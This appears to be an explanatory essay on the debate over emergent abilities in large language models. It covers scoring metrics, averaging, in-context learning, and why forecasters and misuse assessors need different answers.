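Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave a different explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that the same outputs can show a sudden jump or steady progress, depending on how researchers score them. Gwern's toy model of multi-step problems, applied here to digits instead of steps, shows why. As accuracy per digit on an eight-digit answer rises from 60% to 75% to 90%, the chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 2% to 10% to 43%. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) notes that testing only a few model sizes makes such a rise look more sudden.

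Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that the three researchers had scored addition by how many digits were right, and that progress then looked gradual. Wei, Tay and colleagues had already seen something similar on six tasks, where the probability small models assigned to the right answers rose steadily with model size while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought that scoring without partial credit didn't fully explain the jumps in scores, because jumps also appear on multiple-choice tests, where there is only one choice to get right.

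*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) defends the jumps on similar grounds, arguing that some smooth measures improve even when a model has learned nothing about the questions. One of these is the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On a test with four equally common answers, a model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75, which is half as high even though both models are guessing.

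The paper also found that some abilities appear once a model's error in predicting its training text falls below a certain level, even on continuous measures of performance. That would explain why a smaller but better-trained model can have an ability that a larger one lacks.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that averaging scores can also hide progress. As models grew, their scores on hard questions first fell and then rose, while their scores on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. At first these changes cancelled out, so the average barely moved. It climbed quickly once scores on the easy questions began to rise again. Wu and Lo used the separate trends to predict the scale at which the climb would start.

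Schaeffer and colleagues treat the models' outputs as fixed, so their argument can't show what a better prompt would have produced. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) examined the role of prompting in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* and attributed the supposed emergent abilities to a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. On this view, an ability that seems to appear at a certain model size may reflect the model's growing skill at using the examples in its prompt.

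TU Darmstadt's *LLMs*, an announcement of this work, concludes that there is no evidence for the emergence of complex thinking skills linked to particular threats. It recommends that researchers focus on other risks, such as the use of models to generate fake news. But an ability is no less useful because it comes from in-context learning. If a model can do something dangerous when its prompt contains examples, an attacker can supply the examples. Larger models also gain more from examples on many tasks, so in-context learning could produce abilities that tests of smaller models miss.

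### Why a forecaster needs the answer more than a misuse assessor

Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do *with* it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that could not create any by itself. Someone assessing misuse cares about the person's ability. If a novice with a model, a search engine and a hundred demonstrations can carry out an attack, the danger is the same whether the model already had the skill or learned it from the demonstrations.

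The assessor still has to ask how hard the added parts are to get. Anyone can use a search engine, but demonstrations that only an expert could write are hard to get until someone publishes them. The metric dispute also matters less here. A program that is 90% correct may not run, so a sudden rise in the number of working programs matters to an attacker even if the progress behind it was gradual.

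Someone forecasting progress has to know where each gain came from. Suppose a model scores 30% on a test at release and 50% a year later with a better scaffold, and a new model then scores 60% with that scaffold. The two release scores differ by 30 points, but 20 of those points came from the scaffold. If scaffolds stop improving, the next model may add only about 10 points, and a forecaster who expected another 30 would be too optimistic. A forecaster who credits the scaffold with an ability that came from training could make the opposite mistake and predict too little progress.

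The forecaster also needs to know whether a low score hides gradual progress. A model that gets 75% of digits right is much closer to solving eight-digit problems than its 10% score suggests. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* describes the problems a model solves only sometimes as the frontier of its learning. It is reasonable to expect the next gains on these problems, but a test that records one answer per problem can't distinguish them from problems the model never solves.
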